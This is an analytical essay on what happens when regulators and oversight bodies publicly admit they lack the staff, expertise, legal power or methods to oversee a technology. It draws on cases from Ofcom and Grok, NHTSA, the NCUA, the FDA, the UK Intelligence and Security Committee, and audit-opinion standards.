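# When oversight bodies admit they lack the capacity to oversee a technology, and what follows

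## What it means for an oversight body to admit a capacity gap

On 3 February 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, announced that it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, a chatbot from the company xAI. People had used Grok to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children. Ofcom had opened an investigation on 12 January into X, the social network on which the images spread. Ofcom (2026) explained that the UK's Online Safety Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. The Act does not generally cover images that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. Ofcom could still look into whether xAI was keeping children away from pornographic material, but it had no power to pursue the creation of the illegal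 images.

An oversight body, such as Ofcom, is an agency, court, inspector general, auditor or test centre whose job is to check what others do with a technology. Its capacity gap is the difference between what it has to check and what it is able to check. A capacity disclosure is a public statement that this gap exists, made by the body itself or by a panel or auditor officially reporting on it. An admission is a disclosure made by the body itself. Regulators of medicines, cars, aircraft, telecoms and finance have made capacity disclosures or been the subject of them, as have nuclear inspectors and judges who supervise surveillance. AI safety institutes now report limits of their own. These are government bodies that test advanced AI models, usually without power to compel the companies.

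### Four kinds of gap

An oversight body may lack money or staff, expertise, access or legal power, or any known method for doing the job. With more money, it can hire inspectors and, more slowly, specialists. More money does not give it powers that the law withholds, and research it funds into a missing method may fail.

A shortage of money is the most familiar complaint, and a panel's 2007 report on the US Food and Drug Administration is a well-known example. A smaller example comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety agency. In 2003 a Lexus owner, Peter Boddaert, petitioned it to investigate sudden acceleration in Lexus cars. He described three incidents he had experienced and had found 271 similar reports in the agency's complaints database. NHTSA refused, citing its "limited resources". The House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010) later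 quoted the passage in a letter to the Transportation Secretary. It is hard to tell how much the limited resources mattered, because the agency had already said that its data did not show Lexus cars to be over-represented.

By 2010 the committee was more worried about expertise. At a briefing on 18 February, NHTSA officials told committee staff that the agency employed no electrical or software engineers. By some accounts, cars by then contained nearly 100 million lines of code. Since 2000 the agency had received about 2,600 complaints of sudden unintended acceleration in Toyota vehicles, but it had examined Toyota's electronic throttle as a possible cause only once, in 2004. The officials pointed out that the agency could contract with outside specialists, but it had not done so in that investigation.

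The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, disputed that there was a gap. At a House hearing that week, he was asked whether NHTSA had enough experts to analyse vehicle software. He answered "Yes sir, we do" and said the agency employed 125 engineers, some with electrical expertise, according to WardsAuto's *DOT's LaHood Grilled by Congress on NHTSA Abilities, Toyota*. Both accounts could be true if some engineers in other posts had electrical training. Either way, the Department of Transportation brought in NASA to help review the throttle's electronics and software.

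The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions in the United States, lacks legal power, as Ofcom did with Grok. Credit unions increasingly buy their AI from technology companies, which the NCUA has no authority to examine. It once had that authority temporarily, but the grant lapsed. Kelly Lay, an NCUA official, asked Congress for the authority at a hearing in May 2022, as CU Times' *NCUA Details Its AI Programs, Asks Congress for Third-Party Vendor Authority* (2022) reported. American Banker's *NCUA has a regulatory blind spot. Congress must act to eliminate it* gives the agency's side of one incident. After a cyberattack, the vendors would not tell the NCUA for several days how many credit unions were affected, and the agency eventually got a partial list only because a third party volunteered one. A larger budget would not have changed the vendors' answer.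 Without access, an overseer may also have to rely on what those it oversees tell it, as the chief judge of the US surveillance court said of that court in 2013.

The hardest gap to close is the lack of a method. In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, wrote that its conventional techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of a system. A system that has learned its task from data has no such designer. The industry, the agency wrote, "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI". Congress had partly anticipated this problem in a 2018 law that required the agency to plan research on certifying new technologies, which led to the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*. In the meantime, the agency proposes to start with lower-risk uses and learn from them, which in effect limits the technology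 to uses the agency can check.

Nuclear regulation suggests how long such a gap can last. In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encouraged the use of probabilistic risk assessment as far as the state of the art allowed. This method estimates how likely a plant's parts are to fail in combinations that lead to an accident. The state of the art allowed little use of it for digital control systems. The usual technique lays out possible failures as a tree and calculates the chance of each branch. The NRC noted concerns that a static tree misses how software, hardware and the rest of the plant affect one another over time, and that the lack of an agreed model ruled out risk-informed reviews of digital systems. Some years later, *Review of Quantitative Software Reliability Methods* reported that there was still no satisfactory method, that a research plan was under way, and that licensing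 relied on fixed engineering criteria instead.

In June 2026, the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* still listed robust reliability estimates as a challenge. A month later, *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) gave some of the reasons, including limited operating experience and inconsistent classification of failures. Research money had been available throughout, but the researchers also needed a record of failures, which builds up only as plants run.

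### Who discloses it

An oversight body and its reviewer can attribute the same failure to different gaps. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ran a voluntary programme to supervise large investment banks, including Bear Stearns, which collapsed in March 2008. The SEC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published two reports on the programme on 26 September 2008. In a response issued the same day, *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, Christopher Cox said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and attributed the reports' major findings to a lack of legal authority. The inspector general, however, had criticised the SEC for poor oversight of Bear Stearns, according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*.

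Both may have been right, but a body has an obvious interest in naming a gap that only somebody else can fill, and Cox had already been asking Congress for more authority. An admission is better evidence that something is missing than of what is missing. The diagnosis is firmer when an auditor has looked independently and agrees, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has in the NCUA's case. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated a recommendation, first made in 2015, that Congress consider letting the NCUA examine technology suppliers.

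A leak is a disclosure that the body did not authorise. It falls outside the definition of a capacity disclosure because nobody with official standing has vouched for it, though it may be franker than an admission or a finding. Documents that a legislature obtains are similar in this respect. Before a technical meeting in 2004, NHTSA's lead investigator wrote to a Toyota official that the company could "supplement or disregard" some of his suggested agenda items, because "I'm not very knowledgeable on this system". The House committee found the e-mail among papers it had requested and made it public in 2010. This matters for any claim that disclosure alerts firms to a weakness, because Toyota had known about the gap for almost six years before the public did.

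### How auditors grade what they can vouch for

Unlike most oversight bodies, financial auditors have to describe their limits on a fixed scale. The top opinion is unqualified, also called unmodified or "clean", and means that the auditor finds the accounts fair in all material respects. The Irish audit regulator, IAASA, sets out the three lower opinions in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026). Which one applies depends on whether the auditor found errors or could not get enough evidence, and on how far the problem reaches. A problem is material if it is large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. It is pervasive if it goes beyond particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns disclosures that readers need to understand the accounts.

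| What the auditor concludes | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

The two kinds of qualified opinion differ by one word. An auditor who found an error writes that the accounts are fair "except for the effects" of it. One who could not check writes "except for the possible effects". (American usage is looser: the Congressional Research Service (2026) treats "modified" as another word for "qualified", while the Irish standard uses it for all three lower grades.)

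An auditor who disclaims an opinion must explain why evidence is missing. The auditor may not claim to have audited the accounts, and may say only that the client "engaged" the auditor to do so. The same report cannot give a clean opinion on part of the accounts under the same accounting rules, since that would contradict the disclaimer. If evidence is missing because the client's managers restricted the work, the auditor must ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor must normally tell the board, and must look for another way to get the evidence. If there is none and the possible effects on the accounts are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where the law allows and otherwise disclaims.

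Technology regulators have no equivalent rules, and their statements often blur the distinctions between the table's rows. Ofcom's position on the standalone Grok service resembles a disclaimer, because it reached no finding on a service it could not examine. British evaluators gave "limited assurance" on Huawei's telecoms equipment both because they had found faults and because there were things they could not verify. Readers misinterpret "we could not check" if they take it to mean "we found it unsafe" or "we found nothing wrong".

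The scale does not force anyone to act. GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026) explains why GAO again could not give an opinion on the US government's accounts. It has been unable to give one since the first consolidated accounts, for fiscal 1997. Serious financial management problems at the Department of Defense are one of the main causes. The department has never had a clean opinion, yet GAO noted that the President requested $1.5 trillion for it for fiscal 2027, a 44 percent rise in one year. Still, the audits have had effects at the agency level. Only six of 24 major agencies had clean opinions in fiscal 1996, more than 20 had them in each year from 2011 to 2020, and 15 had them in 2025. Congress also passed a law in 2002 to curb improper payments after the yearly audits had shown how large they were.

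### What can follow, and why cause is hard to show

After an oversight body discloses a capacity gap, legislators may give it more money. The regulated industry may take over some of the checking. Firms may exploit the gap, or the public may trust the body more or less than before. The body may gain new powers, or the government may restrict the technology or its supplier. Sometimes nothing happens. Several of these outcomes can follow the same disclosure, and the disclosure may not have caused any of them.

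Disclosures tend to come in the middle of scandals, which usually bring a response of their own, so action that follows an admission may not result from it. The SEC closed its voluntary programme on the day its chairman, Cox, called it fundamentally flawed, but the financial crisis had already emptied the programme. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* observed that there were no US investment bank holding companies left to supervise.

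A body that knows of a gap but keeps quiet leaves no statement to find, so nobody can count how often silent bodies received money or powers anyway. Bodies that admit a gap may also be unusual, for example because they already expect help with it.

Three tests can partly separate the effects of the admission from those of other events. The first is timing, which includes what was already under way before the admission as well as what followed. Within a week of the officials' briefing, WardsAuto reported plans for 66 new NHTSA staff from the hearing at which LaHood defended the agency. That is probably too soon for the briefing to have prompted the plans. The second test is whether decision-makers cited the admission, though politicians may cite a convenient reason or omit an embarrassing one. The third is comparison with similar cases in which no one admitted a capacity gap.

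The timing is fairly consistent with Ofcom's admission having prompted a change in the law. Later in February the government promised to close what it called a legal loophole for chatbots, a pledge that PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* presented as fallout from Grok. On 2 March, 27 days after Ofcom's statement, ministers tabled a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services that it does not cover, and the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April. But the government had already committed to looking at how to regulate chatbots. Ofcom's statement traces that commitment to evidence that the Secretary of State gave to a parliamentary committee on 3 December 2025, a month before the regulator first contacted X about the images. Ofcom was supporting that work when it made its admission, so the admission may have been as much a part of the response as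 a cause of it.

The evidence on whether the government cited Ofcom's admission is suggestive. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, their account of the amendment, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote that the government had identified the Act's uneven coverage "following work with Ofcom", but they did not mention the February statement. On 8 December 2026, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport made a more direct reference in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), noting that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service as it had investigated X. The department was opening a consultation on how to use the new power, with regulations to follow in 2027, so the gap was still open ten months after the admission.

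No regulator that had the same gap but kept silent about it is available for comparison. The next-best comparison is the NCUA, which openly admitted a similar gap but had no scandal on Grok's scale. More than a decade after GAO's first recommendation, it still has no power over technology suppliers. According to FedScoop's *Financial regulators would get more authority over tech providers under House bill*, an earlier bill to grant that power cleared a House committee but never reached a vote of the full chamber, and a credit union trade group opposed a new bill almost as soon as it appeared in 2026. The contrast suggests that the scandal did more than the admission to move the British government. The comparison is loose because British ministers already had a suitable bill before Parliament, while the NCUA had to persuade Congress to pass a new one over the industry's objections.

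## How admissions are made public and what holds them back

An official who discovers a capacity gap normally tells a superior, who may not pass the information on. The head of the body, who answers for its performance, has to approve making the gap public, and often so does a budget office that has already set the body's budget. In the United States, three regular reports reduce their discretion over what to disclose.

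### What US agencies have to disclose

The Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982 requires the head of each executive agency to evaluate its internal controls every year and send the president and Congress a signed statement on whether they meet the required standards. If the controls fall short, the head must list the material weaknesses and give a timetable for correcting them. The public can read the statements, except for anything the government must keep secret. The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, has agencies grade themselves on a scale much like the one auditors use. An agency gives an unmodified statement if it has no material weaknesses, a modified statement if it has some, and a statement of no assurance if the weaknesses are pervasive or it has no process for finding them.

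A regulator can complete this exercise without disclosing that it cannot check the industry it oversees. The controls named in the Act cover lawful spending, the protection of assets and proper accounts. OMB's guidance adds the effectiveness of programmes, but the agency's head decides whether a weakness is serious enough to report outside the agency. For example, a car safety agency with no software engineers could keep proper accounts and give itself a clean statement.

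Inspectors general have more freedom to report such a gap. Under the Reports Consolidation Act of 2000, an agency's inspector general writes a yearly statement of the agency's most serious management and performance challenges. The agency must include the statement in its annual report, and the agency's head may comment on it but not change it. This protection depends on the inspector's job security. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law.

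GAO works for Congress, so no agency head or president edits its High-Risk List. GAO started the list in 1990 and updates it every two years, at the start of each new Congress. The list covers programmes that are vulnerable to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement, or that need a thorough overhaul. GAO considers public safety and national security, among other factors, and if the risk is purely financial, at least $1 billion must be at stake. To get off the list, an agency needs committed leadership, a plan, monitoring, demonstrated progress and "capacity", meaning the people and resources to fix the problem. GAO added the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical products in 2009, two years after the panel's report on that agency. A listing doesn't oblige anyone to fund a fix, and the Defense Department's financial management has been on the list since 1995.

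### What budget clearance keeps out

Agencies cannot use any of these reports to ask for what they think they need. The Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 has long barred US officials from asking Congress for more money than the president requests unless Congress asks them first. In Circular A-11, OMB instructs agency witnesses to answer legislators' questions frankly but not to volunteer opinions that depart from the president's programme. An agency's original request to OMB stays confidential. An official can therefore tell a committee how many factories the agency inspected last year, but cannot volunteer that it needs another $200 million to inspect the rest. It is also awkward for officials to describe a gap in detail while defending the budget that leaves it open.

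OMB also clears draft laws and testimony, so an agency that lacks legal power faces much the same obstacle. A 1974 law exempts several financial regulators, including the SEC and the NCUA, as long as they make clear that the views are their own. That probably made it easier for Christopher Cox at the SEC and Kelly Lay at the NCUA to ask Congress openly for more authority. The public record may therefore over-represent financial regulators, since officials at other agencies with similar gaps needed permission to speak.

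The simplest way around clearance is for a legislator to ask an official what the agency needs. The official may then give a "professional judgement", as the FDA commissioner did in 2008 when he broke with the president's budget. This works only if the legislator knows what to ask and the official is willing to embarrass the White House.

An official takes less risk when an advisory panel reports a shortage of capacity than when the official does. The panel's outside members are not asking for money on the agency's behalf, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires such panels to meet in public and open their records. But the agency often chooses the panel's members and the question they answer, so a panel that finds a shortage may be saying what the agency's leaders wanted to hear. Its findings deserve more weight when it also criticises those leaders.

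A few bodies have a legal right to show Congress their own figures, in what is often called a bypass budget. The best-known belongs to the National Cancer Institute, a research body. Since 1971 its director has sent the president an estimate of the institute's needs to pass on to Congress, without changes by the officials in between. Among regulators, the Consumer Product Safety Commission has to send its budget request to Congress and OMB at the same time, so legislators can see what the president cut. Since 2008 inspectors general have had a narrower right to say in the budget itself if the president's request would substantially inhibit their work. These arrangements make disclosure routine, which protects the official but also makes it easier to ignore what is disclosed. Congress usually gives the cancer institute much less than its bypass budget proposes.

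Public reports can stop if no law requires them, as happened at CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models.

### When candour pays

Even an official who is free to speak may prefer not to. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives one reason in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA that treats the agency's reputation as a source of its power. Drug companies, doctors, scientists, patients and members of Congress judge the agency on different things: its results, its technical skill, its fairness in following procedure, and its commitment to protecting people. An action that pleases one audience can therefore damage the agency's reputation with another. If the FDA told Congress that its scientists could not keep up with new drugs, it might win sympathy and money, but drug companies might also learn that they had less scrutiny to fear.

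An agency should therefore be most reluctant to admit a gap in the skill it is best known for. It should speak more freely about a newer task, where it has less reputation to lose, or when the audience it most depends on already doubts it. A shortage of money is also easier to admit than a shortage of competence. *Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence* (2013), a study of Israel's banking regulator by Moshe Maor, Sharon Gilad and Pazit Ben-Nun Bloom, offers some support for this. The regulator tended to ignore public criticism in areas where its reputation was strong and to answer it where its reputation was weaker or still forming. But the study covers only one regulator, and replying to critics is not the same as volunteering a weakness.

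In *The Reputational Basis of Public Accountability* (2016), Madalina Busuioc and Martin Lodge argue that agencies and legislators both put their effort where it helps their own reputations. This departs from the usual view that legislators want information and agencies hold it back. An agency may explain itself well beyond its legal duty on matters central to its identity and do the minimum elsewhere. A legislator who would gain nothing from a hearing may not hold one, and an admission in an annual report may then go unread. The argument is compatible with Carpenter's prediction, even though it has agencies talking most about their core work, because an agency can discuss that work at length without mentioning what it cannot do. Candour about a gap also seems to require an audience that will reward it or is about to find out anyway.

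Fear of blame can supply that condition. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood extended the argument to officials and organisations in *The Blame Game* (2011). One strategy he describes is arranging formal responsibility so that blame falls on somebody else. An admission can do this, because once a regulator has told legislators in writing that it cannot inspect a technology, they share responsibility for the next accident. This suggests that oversight bodies will tend to admit a gap when harm looks likely and somebody else controls the remedy, and to stay silent when the gap is their own fault or they would first be asked why they had not spoken up years ago. Cox's appeal to missing legal powers fits this pattern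 well.

A body may also exaggerate its lack of capacity. William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) modelled officials as people who want larger budgets and know more than legislators do about what their work costs. On that view, a body claims a capacity gap to start negotiating for more money. The suspicion is reasonable, but a body can want more money and also need it. Even without an auditor's agreement, a claim is more believable if it embarrasses the body making it or if outsiders can check the figures. NHTSA's admission about its engineers was more embarrassing than a general complaint about workload would have been.

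### The Intelligence and Security Committee's complaint

The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee had strong reasons to speak and could blame somebody else for its lack of capacity. Its nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, oversee MI5, MI6, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and several other bodies. Since 1994 its staff have been employed by the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. In 2013 the committee gained oversight of two units inside that department. The government agreed that the staff should move out and promised safeguards until they did. A plan to move them to Parliament fell through, and according to the committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), ministers and officials later ignored the safeguards completely.

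On 1 May 2025 the Intelligence and Security Committee announced an "oversight crisis". Its *Press Notice Covering the Work of the Committee* (2025) warned that without more resources the committee could not "keep its doors open". The chair, Lord Beamish, issued the warning as a press notice because the new committee had not yet produced an annual report. A report would also have had to go to the prime minister before publication, to be checked for anything that could harm the intelligence agencies' work.

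This was the most forceful complaint, but not the first. In its previous annual report, in December 2023, the committee had raised concerns about a "concerted effort" to undermine scrutiny of the agencies. Julian Lewis, the chair until May 2024, spoke about the problem in five Commons debates before the end of 2024.

A partial check for exaggeration, using the committee's figures, shows that it understated its case in May, when it said only that its resources "have not increased since 2013". In 2013 it had an agreed budget of £1.84 million and the equivalent of 15.1 full-time staff. By 2024/25 the Cabinet Office had cut the budget by 23 percent, to £1.425 million, and the staff by 40 percent, to nine. Over the same period the Joint Intelligence Organisation, one of the two Cabinet Office units, grew from just over 50 staff to 116, and the Home Office's Homeland Security Group grew from just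 over 500 to 1,229.

The May notice also overstated the gap in oversight. It said that around £3 billion of public money was being spent "for which there is no oversight capability", but in December the committee described £3 billion as the rise since 2014 in yearly spending by the bodies it oversees. That increase would escape oversight only if the committee's work had to grow in proportion to spending. The committee also wrote in December that its problems had at times left it unable to perform its statutory functions, but its account of its resources does not identify any function that lapsed. It held 23 full meetings between April 2023 and May 2024 and published reports on China and on international partnerships. The shortage was real, but its effect on the quality of oversight is hard to judge from outside, partly because so much of the work is secret.

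Shortly before the 2024 election, the previous deputy prime minister agreed that the committee could have 15 extra staff, but officials had not acted on this before Parliament dissolved. The committee asked again in January 2025. That April it learned that its budget for the new financial year would fall further, to £1.363 million. On 13 May, twelve days after the notice, officials confirmed in writing that it could have the 15 staff for the short term. The public complaint therefore cannot have secured the original agreement, but it may well have ended the delay.

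The government did not give the complaint any credit. In June, an opposition speaker used the complaint against ministers in the Commons, saying that the committee "just wants the basics", as Westminster Brief's *Intelligence and Security Committee* records. Asked whether the Cabinet Office would publish a response to the notice, the minister Abena Oppong-Asare said only that the department was "engaging constructively", according to *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records. On 14 July the committee met the prime minister for the first time in over ten years, although he had offered the meeting the previous December. By the end of 2025 the committee was recruiting, and its *Press Notice* (2025) on its annual report called the July meeting "a very positive reset".

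Beamish later told the House of Lords, in February 2026, that the previous Conservative government had cut the committee's budget and that the budget rose after the meeting with the prime minister (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026). But the cut to £1.363 million came nine months after Labour, Beamish's own party, took office. Blaming former ministers carries little risk for a speaker and avoids criticising those who will decide the next budget.

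The committee has made less progress on independence. In March 2024 it decided that it wanted a separate office linked to Parliament, which it expects will require a change to the Justice and Security Act 2013. This was still under negotiation in February 2026, when Lewis raised the Cabinet Office's "dominant role" in the Commons (Lewis, *Cabinet Office*, 2026). In April the minister Dan Jarvis confirmed the extra money but said officials were still working with the committee to identify "the best operating model" (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). By early December 2026, the committee still appears not to have had any announcement that its staff had left the Cabinet Office.

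Jarvis also said that the Cabinet Office was reviewing the memorandum that lists the bodies the committee oversees. Nobody had updated it since its publication more than a decade earlier. From 2018, governments moved security work into departments such as Business and Trade, whose parliamentary committees cannot routinely handle classified papers. The committee had complained about this in its annual reports for four years. Any change to the memorandum needs the prime minister's agreement.

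Meanwhile the committee has taken on more work. In February 2026 the Commons demanded government papers about Lord Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington, and the committee became involved in reviewing what the government wanted to withhold on national security grounds. In May a minister was asked whether the committee's new money covered legal advice independent of government lawyers, and declined to comment (Parallel Parliament, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, 2026). On 5 November the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, Catherine Little (2026), wrote to Beamish that more papers were on the way. She said her officials would decide which might need redacting and would contact the committee's staff about referring those to it.

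## When legislators respond with money

The Intelligence and Security Committee wanted 15 more staff, while advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Congress in 2008 that the agency's direct funding needed to more than double within five years. The FDA case is a good test of whether disclosing a capacity gap brings in money, because the advisers specified how much the agency needed each year and Congress's budget decisions are public.

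### The FDA's advisers name a price

In December 2006 the FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, asked the agency's outside advisory body, the Science Board, whether the FDA's science and technology could support its work. The Board gave the question to a panel of 33 people, most from industry, universities and other government agencies. The panel's report, *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2007), concluded that the FDA could not fulfil its mission. Its scientific base had eroded, it had too few scientists with the right skills, and its computers kept failing. Inspectors still wrote their reports by hand, and the system for screening imports could not distinguish road salt from table salt. Congress was paying for about as many staff as it had two decades earlier, although the workload had grown considerably.

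The panel found many of the same complaints in earlier reviews of the FDA, along with a consistent failure to make the changes the reviewers wanted. It had been instructed to look for scientific gaps and not to examine resources, but it decided that it could not separate the two.

On 4 February 2008 President Bush sent Congress his budget for fiscal 2009, the year starting that October. It proposed raising the FDA's budget authority (the money Congress grants directly, excluding industry fees) by $51 million, or 3 percent. *The FDA FY2009 Budget Request* (Johnson, Lister and colleagues, 2008) noted that about half of the increase would go on pay rises. The same day, four Democratic chairmen of House committees and subcommittees wrote to Gail Cassell, who had led the panel. In their letter, which appears in *Chairmen Seek to Address FDA Funding Crisis in Budget* (Office of Nancy Pelosi, 2008),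 they called the president's figure "grossly inadequate" and asked her what it would cost to fix the problems. The Science Board had already dissolved the panel, so they suggested that she reconvene whichever members were available.

Cassell replied three weeks later with the FDA Science Board's *FDA Science and Mission at Risk* (2008), a set of cost estimates with the same title as the original report. The panel wanted to raise the FDA's base of $1.495 billion by $375 million in fiscal 2009, another $450 million in 2010, and another $460 million in each of the next three years, bringing it to $3.7 billion a year by 2013. Of the extra $2.2 billion, $800 million would go to drug safety and new biology, $755 million to food safety, and $450 million to computer systems.

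The panel's estimates were rough. FDA officials had to support the president's budget, so they could not supply their own figures, and the agency had no database of its past budgets. The panel relied instead on public information and the judgement of its members, who included a former chief executive of the drug company Merck and others who had run large research budgets.

### A quick response in 2008

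John Dingell, one of the four chairmen, pointed out that the panel wanted about seven times what the president had proposed. Von Eschenbach then told the *Wall Street Journal* that he too had asked for more than the White House proposed, an "unusual public departure" from the administration's line, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Needs Larger Budget, Agency Science Board Says*. In May he published his own estimate that the FDA needed another $275 million. *FDA FY2009 Appropriations* (Johnson, Lister and colleagues, 2008) records that the president added that amount to his 2009 request on 9 June. Three weeks later Congress passed a supplement of $150 million, which the agency could spend until September 2009.

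The regular budget for 2009 did not pass until the following March. It gave the FDA $1,816 million, excluding rent and buildings, as the panel's figure did. The president's amended request was $1,814 million on the same basis, and the panel had recommended $1,870 million, so Congress in effect gave the commissioner what he had asked for. The panel's larger figure may have made his look moderate. The FDA also seems to have spent nearly all of the supplement in fiscal 2009, which would bring its total for the year to about $1.97 billion, roughly $100 million more than the panel had asked for.

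The White House went from offering $51 million to offering $326 million in four months, and I think the panel's report was partly responsible. The chairmen's letter relied on the panel's findings throughout, and the panel's reply gave them a figure to compare with the president's. There were other pressures too. In early 2008 patients died after receiving contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, and legislators were already worried about imported food and drugs. Funding had also begun to rise before the report could have had much effect. Budget authority for fiscal 2008 was $137 million higher than the year before, and the president signed that budget three weeks after the panel submitted its findings.

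### Five years of budgets

Congress did not keep up the pace. The table compares the panel's figures with what Congress provided for the same purposes. The amounts provided are sums of the programme lines in the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration Appropriations for FY2010* (2009) for the first two years and its *Public Health Service Agencies* for the other three. They exclude rent, buildings and the 2008 supplement.

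| Fiscal year | Panel's figure ($m) | Congress provided ($m) | Shortfall ($m) | Share of the requested increase over 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1,870 | 1,816 | 54 | 86% |
| 2010 | 2,320 | 2,107 | 213 | 74% |
| 2011 | 2,780 | 2,198 | 582 | 55% |
| 2012 | 3,240 | 2,231 | 1,009 | 42% |
| 2013 | 3,700 | 2,068 | 1,632 | 26% |

The 2013 figure reflects the sequester, a round of automatic spending cuts across the government. It also omits a separate line for food and drug safety, which the Congressional Research Service put at $46 million and FDA's *Fiscal Year 2015 Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committees* put at $8.7 million. Over the five years, Congress provided a little under half of the extra money the panel wanted.

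Much of the FDA's budget increase went to rising costs. In 2008 the FDA and the White House budget office accepted that the agency's costs grew by 5.8 percent a year. At that rate, the FDA would have needed about $1.98 billion in 2013 to keep up, and it got $2.07 billion. This comparison probably understates the real gain, because the government froze federal pay scales for part of the period. But the FDA was also taking on new work, including carrying out a major food safety law passed in 2011.

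Congress also allocated the money more according to its own priorities than the panel's. Food accounted for about a third of the increase the panel wanted by 2013, but nearly half of the increase Congress had provided by 2012.

The slowdown coincided with a change in control of the House. In June 2010 a House subcommittee approved $2.571 billion in total budget authority for the FDA for fiscal 2011, more than the president's request of $2.508 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration FY2011 Budget and Appropriations*. Republicans won the House that November on a promise to cut spending, and the Democrats who had asked for the panel's estimates no longer chaired any committees. The FDA ended up with $2.460 billion.

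The panel had measured the FDA's needs, but legislators could describe the same record as generous by looking at the agency's growth. According to a statement for a House appropriations hearing in March 2014, the FDA's budget authority had grown by 49 percent and its staff by 32 percent since 2008, the year before President Obama took office, and few agencies had seen increases on that scale (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014).

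Between fiscal 2010 and 2015, the FDA's budget authority rose by 10 percent. Over the same years, annual funding from Congress rose by about 12 percent at the Indian Health Service, which provides care to Native Americans, but fell by about 6 percent at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and by 18 percent at the agency that funds community health centres. Money from the 2010 health care law more than made up for the cuts at both agencies, so this rough comparison does not show that the panel's report was still protecting the FDA's budget.

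In September 2015 the Science Board published a follow-up, *Mission Possible*. It found significant progress, including a new Office of the Chief Scientist, according to ASPET (2015), a society of pharmacologists. But it judged the FDA's mission to be still "at risk" because responsibilities had again grown faster than resources, according to the Alliance for Stronger FDA's *FDA Mission Still "at Risk" Says Science Board* (2015). The Alliance lobbies for a larger FDA budget, so it had good reason to stress that finding.

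### Conditional money for NHTSA

In 2010 NHTSA, the car safety agency, lacked expertise in electronics, so it first sought help from other agencies. The Department of Transportation brought in NASA and asked the Justice Department to help sort and analyse the documents in its Toyota inquiry. In February 2011 NASA's engineers reported that they had found no electronic fault that could cause large unintended throttle openings. They added that nobody could realistically prove that such a complex system could not cause them.

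The president's budget for fiscal 2011 already included the 66 new staff that WardsAuto reported. He had sent it to Congress more than two weeks before NHTSA officials told the House committee that they had no software engineers. Congress addressed the lack of expertise more directly in a transport law of July 2012, which required NHTSA to set up a council on vehicle electronics and software and a recruitment programme for young engineers. Earlier that year, a National Academies panel had warned that the agency could not realistically employ specialists in every new technology and had suggested a standing group of outside advisers.

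A second scandal raised more questions about NHTSA's budget. In 2014 General Motors began recalling cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the air bags. The defect killed more than 100 people, and NHTSA had twice decided not to open an investigation. In June 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit, *Inadequate Data and Processes Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*. It found that the defects office did not follow standard statistical practice, that some of the staff who interpreted test results had no training in statistics, and that one person did the first screening of hundreds of complaints a day. The inspector general made 17 recommendations.

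The president's budget for fiscal 2016 had already proposed roughly tripling funding for the defects office, to about $31 million, and more than doubling its staff. The audit gave legislators a reason to hesitate. At a Senate hearing that month, Claire McCaskill, a Democrat who saw management as the main problem, told NHTSA's head that she would not support more money until she saw progress on the agency's internal failings.

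The FAST Act, a transport law of December 2015, authorised about $133 million for NHTSA's vehicle safety work in fiscal 2016. It authorised a further $46 million that year, rising to about $70 million by 2020, if the Transportation Secretary certified that NHTSA had carried out all 17 recommendations. The agency had promised to finish them by the end of June 2016. It is unclear whether any Secretary signed the certification.

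The condition was weaker than it looked, because an authorisation only sets a ceiling, and legislators can exceed it in the separate appropriations law that supplies the money. Two weeks after the FAST Act, before NHTSA could have met the condition, Congress gave the vehicle safety account about $153 million for fiscal 2016. That was $23 million more than the year before and well above the basic ceiling. The account received about $180 million in 2017.

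It is also hard to tell when an agency has completed a reform. In February 2016 the inspector general reported that NHTSA had acted on ten recommendations from a 2011 audit but had no reliable way of making sure its staff followed the new procedures. A 2023 audit found that the defects office was still missing its own deadlines for investigations.

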